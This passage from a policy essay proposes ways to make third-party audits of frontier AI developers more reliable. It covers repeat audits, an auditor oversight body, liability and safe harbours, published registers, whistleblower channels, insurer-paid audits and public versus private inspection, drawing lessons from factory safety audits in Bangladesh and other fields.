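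The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for this remedy, but the Comptroller's second reading of New York's bias audits and the repeat visits in Bangladesh also support it. Of the hazards on record in Bangladesh by June 2026, inspectors found 39% after a factory's first inspection. Some of these must have been new, and inspectors may have missed others the first time.

For AI, a second team can repeat capability tests and check whether monitoring covers what the developer says it does, if the developer keeps the logs and a copy of the model. A second audit is a weak check on claims that a model will not cause a catastrophe, because two teams using similar methods may agree and both be wrong, as the many audits at Hansae probably were. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors record their questions and pass marks before they see any results. This would at least let a second team see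 whether the first had changed them afterwards.

Government institutes are the most plausible second teams because they do not compete for the developer's business. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues, and is considerably larger than METR. Its American counterpart has far less. A developer may object that a second team doubles the number of outsiders who know its secrets. To limit that exposure, the team could work on the developer's premises and examine only a sample of the first team's conclusions.

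### An auditor of the auditors

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after Enron and other accounting scandals. It sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would be a non-profit that could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. Inspections would raise q and sanctions would raise L.

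Experience in the older fields suggests that an overseer's powers matter less than whether it uses them. Gujarat's regulator could have disqualified dishonest auditors but paid little attention to their reports, whereas Verra suspended the auditors of the Chinese rice projects. Brundage and colleagues cite as precedents the PCAOB and the private bodies that oversee American securities firms and the electricity grid. These examples show that such bodies can exist, but they don't show how much one would improve AI audits.

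Because there are few frontier developers, an overseer could inspect every important audit each year instead of a sample. Expelling an evaluator would be harder, because there are few of those too. If only five organisations could do the work, expelling one would remove a fifth of them, and all five would know that the overseer was reluctant to do it. Penalties for individuals would be easier to use. Brundage and colleagues say that making lead auditors sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing. An overseer could bar a careless signatory from leading audits without closing the organisation.

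An overseer would compete with developers and evaluators for the same experts, so Brundage and colleagues want it to pay more than government salaries. They also want several governments to appoint its board, with many members from outside both AI and auditing, so that neither the industry nor any single government controls it.

### Suing the auditor

Legal liability should raise L, because an auditor that carelessly passed a dangerous operation would have to compensate the victims. Lawsuits over factory disasters show how rarely this happens. The Rana Plaza workers lost in Canada partly because Bureau Veritas had never agreed to inspect the building's structure. After the Ali Enterprises fire, an Italian government body recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture to the families, but did not order it to pay damages. In 2019, a German court dismissed the families' case against KiK,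 the factory's main customer, because they had sued too late.

These results give auditors a reason to agree to narrow contracts. If liability depends on what the auditor promised to examine, the auditor is safest leaving out the largest hazard. A law that made AI auditors liable would therefore need to set a minimum scope, so that a developer and its auditor could not agree to exclude the riskiest internal models.

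Victims of AI would find it harder to sue than the families in Karachi, who knew which factory had burned and who had certified it. They would also recover little money. If an attack using an AI system did \$1 billion of damage, an evaluator with \$10 million in assets could pay only 1% of it. With a 2% chance of exposure, the evaluator's expected loss would be \$200,000, no matter how far the damage exceeded its assets.

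Lawsuits can also come from the developer. If s is the chance that a developer sues over an adverse report and D is the cost of defending the case, lying pays when

r × V + s × D > q × L

A 2% chance of a lawsuit that costs \$5 million to defend adds \$100,000 to the expected cost of an honest report, which cancels half of the \$200,000 deterrent in the example. A developer is also better placed to sue than the victims, since it knows who wrote the report and already has lawyers.

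Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, which is legal protection for auditors. If well drafted, it would make s close to zero and leave L intact for careless auditors. It would also stop developers from suspending the accounts of researchers who test their models properly. Developers could promise evaluators in a contract not to retaliate, without waiting for legislation.

### Publishing the results

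Publication raises q because it lets more people compare an audit with what they know. Campaigners later used the Bangladesh Accord's published findings to show what TÜV Rheinland's audit of Multifabs had left out. Anyone can still look up inspection reports and repair plans for individual factories in the International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh*.

Publication rules can backfire when the audited company can choose not to publish. Nearly all the audits that the New York students found reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had reason not to publish, since a poor ratio could lead to a discrimination lawsuit. A lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines, which come to at most \$547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. New York also has no central register, so each employer posts its own audit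 wherever it likes.

An AI rule should require developers to register an audit before it begins, so that outsiders notice if no report appears. This has already worked informally, because METR could say publicly that its review of Anthropic's risk report was under way. The register could also list the auditor, the scope, the fee, the staff-days and any evidence the developer refused to provide, none of which would help a rival train a model.

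The evidence itself is harder to publish because some of it would help competitors or criminals. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the developer's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. Readers would still have to trust the auditor's judgement, but the developer would no longer make the final decision on what to hide.

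### Protecting people who speak up

Workers can tell an auditor what the documents leave out. This helps honest auditors find problems, and it raises q for dishonest ones because a worker might contradict them. The Bangladesh complaints system had resolved more than 1,831 complaints, according to an undated page by IndustriALL. In November 2025 the system also began taking complaints on subjects beyond health and safety, according to International Accord's *Expansion of the Worker Complaints Mechanism in Bangladesh* (2025).

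A complainant's name is harder to keep secret at an AI developer than in a factory. Almost anyone in a factory might have reported a locked exit, but perhaps only five engineers at an AI developer know that a particular monitoring system failed in March, and their managers know who they are. Confidentiality alone would not protect those engineers. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that they need a written rule that telling an approved evaluator is not a leak, and a ban on retaliation enforced by someone outside the company. Brundage and colleagues also support protected channels and financial rewards for whistleblowers.

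The reporting channel needs regular testing. New York's agency might have taken the small number of complaints as a sign that employers were obeying the law, but the Comptroller's test calls showed that most complaints would have been misrouted. A regulator or evaluator could send similar test reports through a developer's internal channel and count how many arrive.

Many employees of AI developers own shares in their company, so a damaging disclosure could cost them money, and the people most at risk from a model usually don't work for its developer. Auditors would therefore also need a way to hear from customers and the public.

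### Payment by insurers

An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants to know how likely they are. If the insurer hires the auditor, V comes from a client that loses money when a report is falsely reassuring, so a lenient auditor would be the one at risk of losing the contract. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention for this reason, but they acknowledge that evidence on alternative payment models is limited.

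Audits by insurers work best when accidents are common enough to price and small enough to cover. Nineteenth-century boiler associations could learn from many boilers and repeated explosions. An insurer of frontier AI developers would have few clients, little accident history and possible losses too large for any insurer to cover. With a policy limit of \$100 million, it would lose the same amount in a \$100 million accident as in a \$10 billion one, so it would have no financial reason to pay for an audit of whether losses could exceed the limit.

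Some insurers are moving to exclude harm caused by AI, while others offer special policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, so that companies know whether they have cover. They expect insurance to be more useful for the everyday risks of deploying AI than for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. For example, a bank's insurer could charge less if the bank uses an audited model, and many banks together might persuade the developer to accept an audit. But this would do little about a dangerous model that the developer uses only internally.

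Insurers also cannot demand access unless the developer wants insurance. A rich developer can pay for ordinary losses itself, so governments would have to require insurance, or at least require it of their own suppliers, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

### Private auditors or public inspectors?

Assigned auditors, repeat audits and an overseer all require a body with authority over the developer. Stein et al. and Brundage et al. disagree about how much of the auditing that body should do itself.

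Stein and colleagues divide an audit into designing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. In American aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state assesses the auditors. Stein and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to risk and the sensitivity of the information. For AI, they would therefore have public bodies take part in tests that examine a model's internals, and leave tests that only query the model to private firms.

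Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, capacity and speed. But they too want governments to approve the overseer's standards, and they see legal mandates as a backup in case market pressure fails. Both proposals put private auditors under public supervision, and they differ mainly over who should perform the most sensitive tests.

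Neither position has direct evidence. Stein and colleagues did not measure which division of the work catches more failures, so a common arrangement could still be a poor one. Some of Brundage's co-authors would gain business from a private system, but the paper's point about capacity is strong because Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the US or EU could need hundreds of employees, and private evaluators would want to hire many of the same people.

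The main reason to involve governments is access. Private evaluators depend on invitations, and changing how they are paid doesn't by itself change that. Legislation can make access compulsory, as the EU's does for audits of large online platforms. But governments have their own conflicts of interest, because they buy AI systems, want their national companies to stay ahead, and may not welcome findings that embarrass them or those companies. A private evaluator appointed by a public body, with legal rights to access systems and publish findings, would be harder for the developer or the government to silence than a government inspector.

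Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend a payment model, while Stein and colleagues would fund public institutes and outside auditors from a mix of public budgets and industry fees. Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays, so legislators could take that choice away from developers now and settle the funding formula later.
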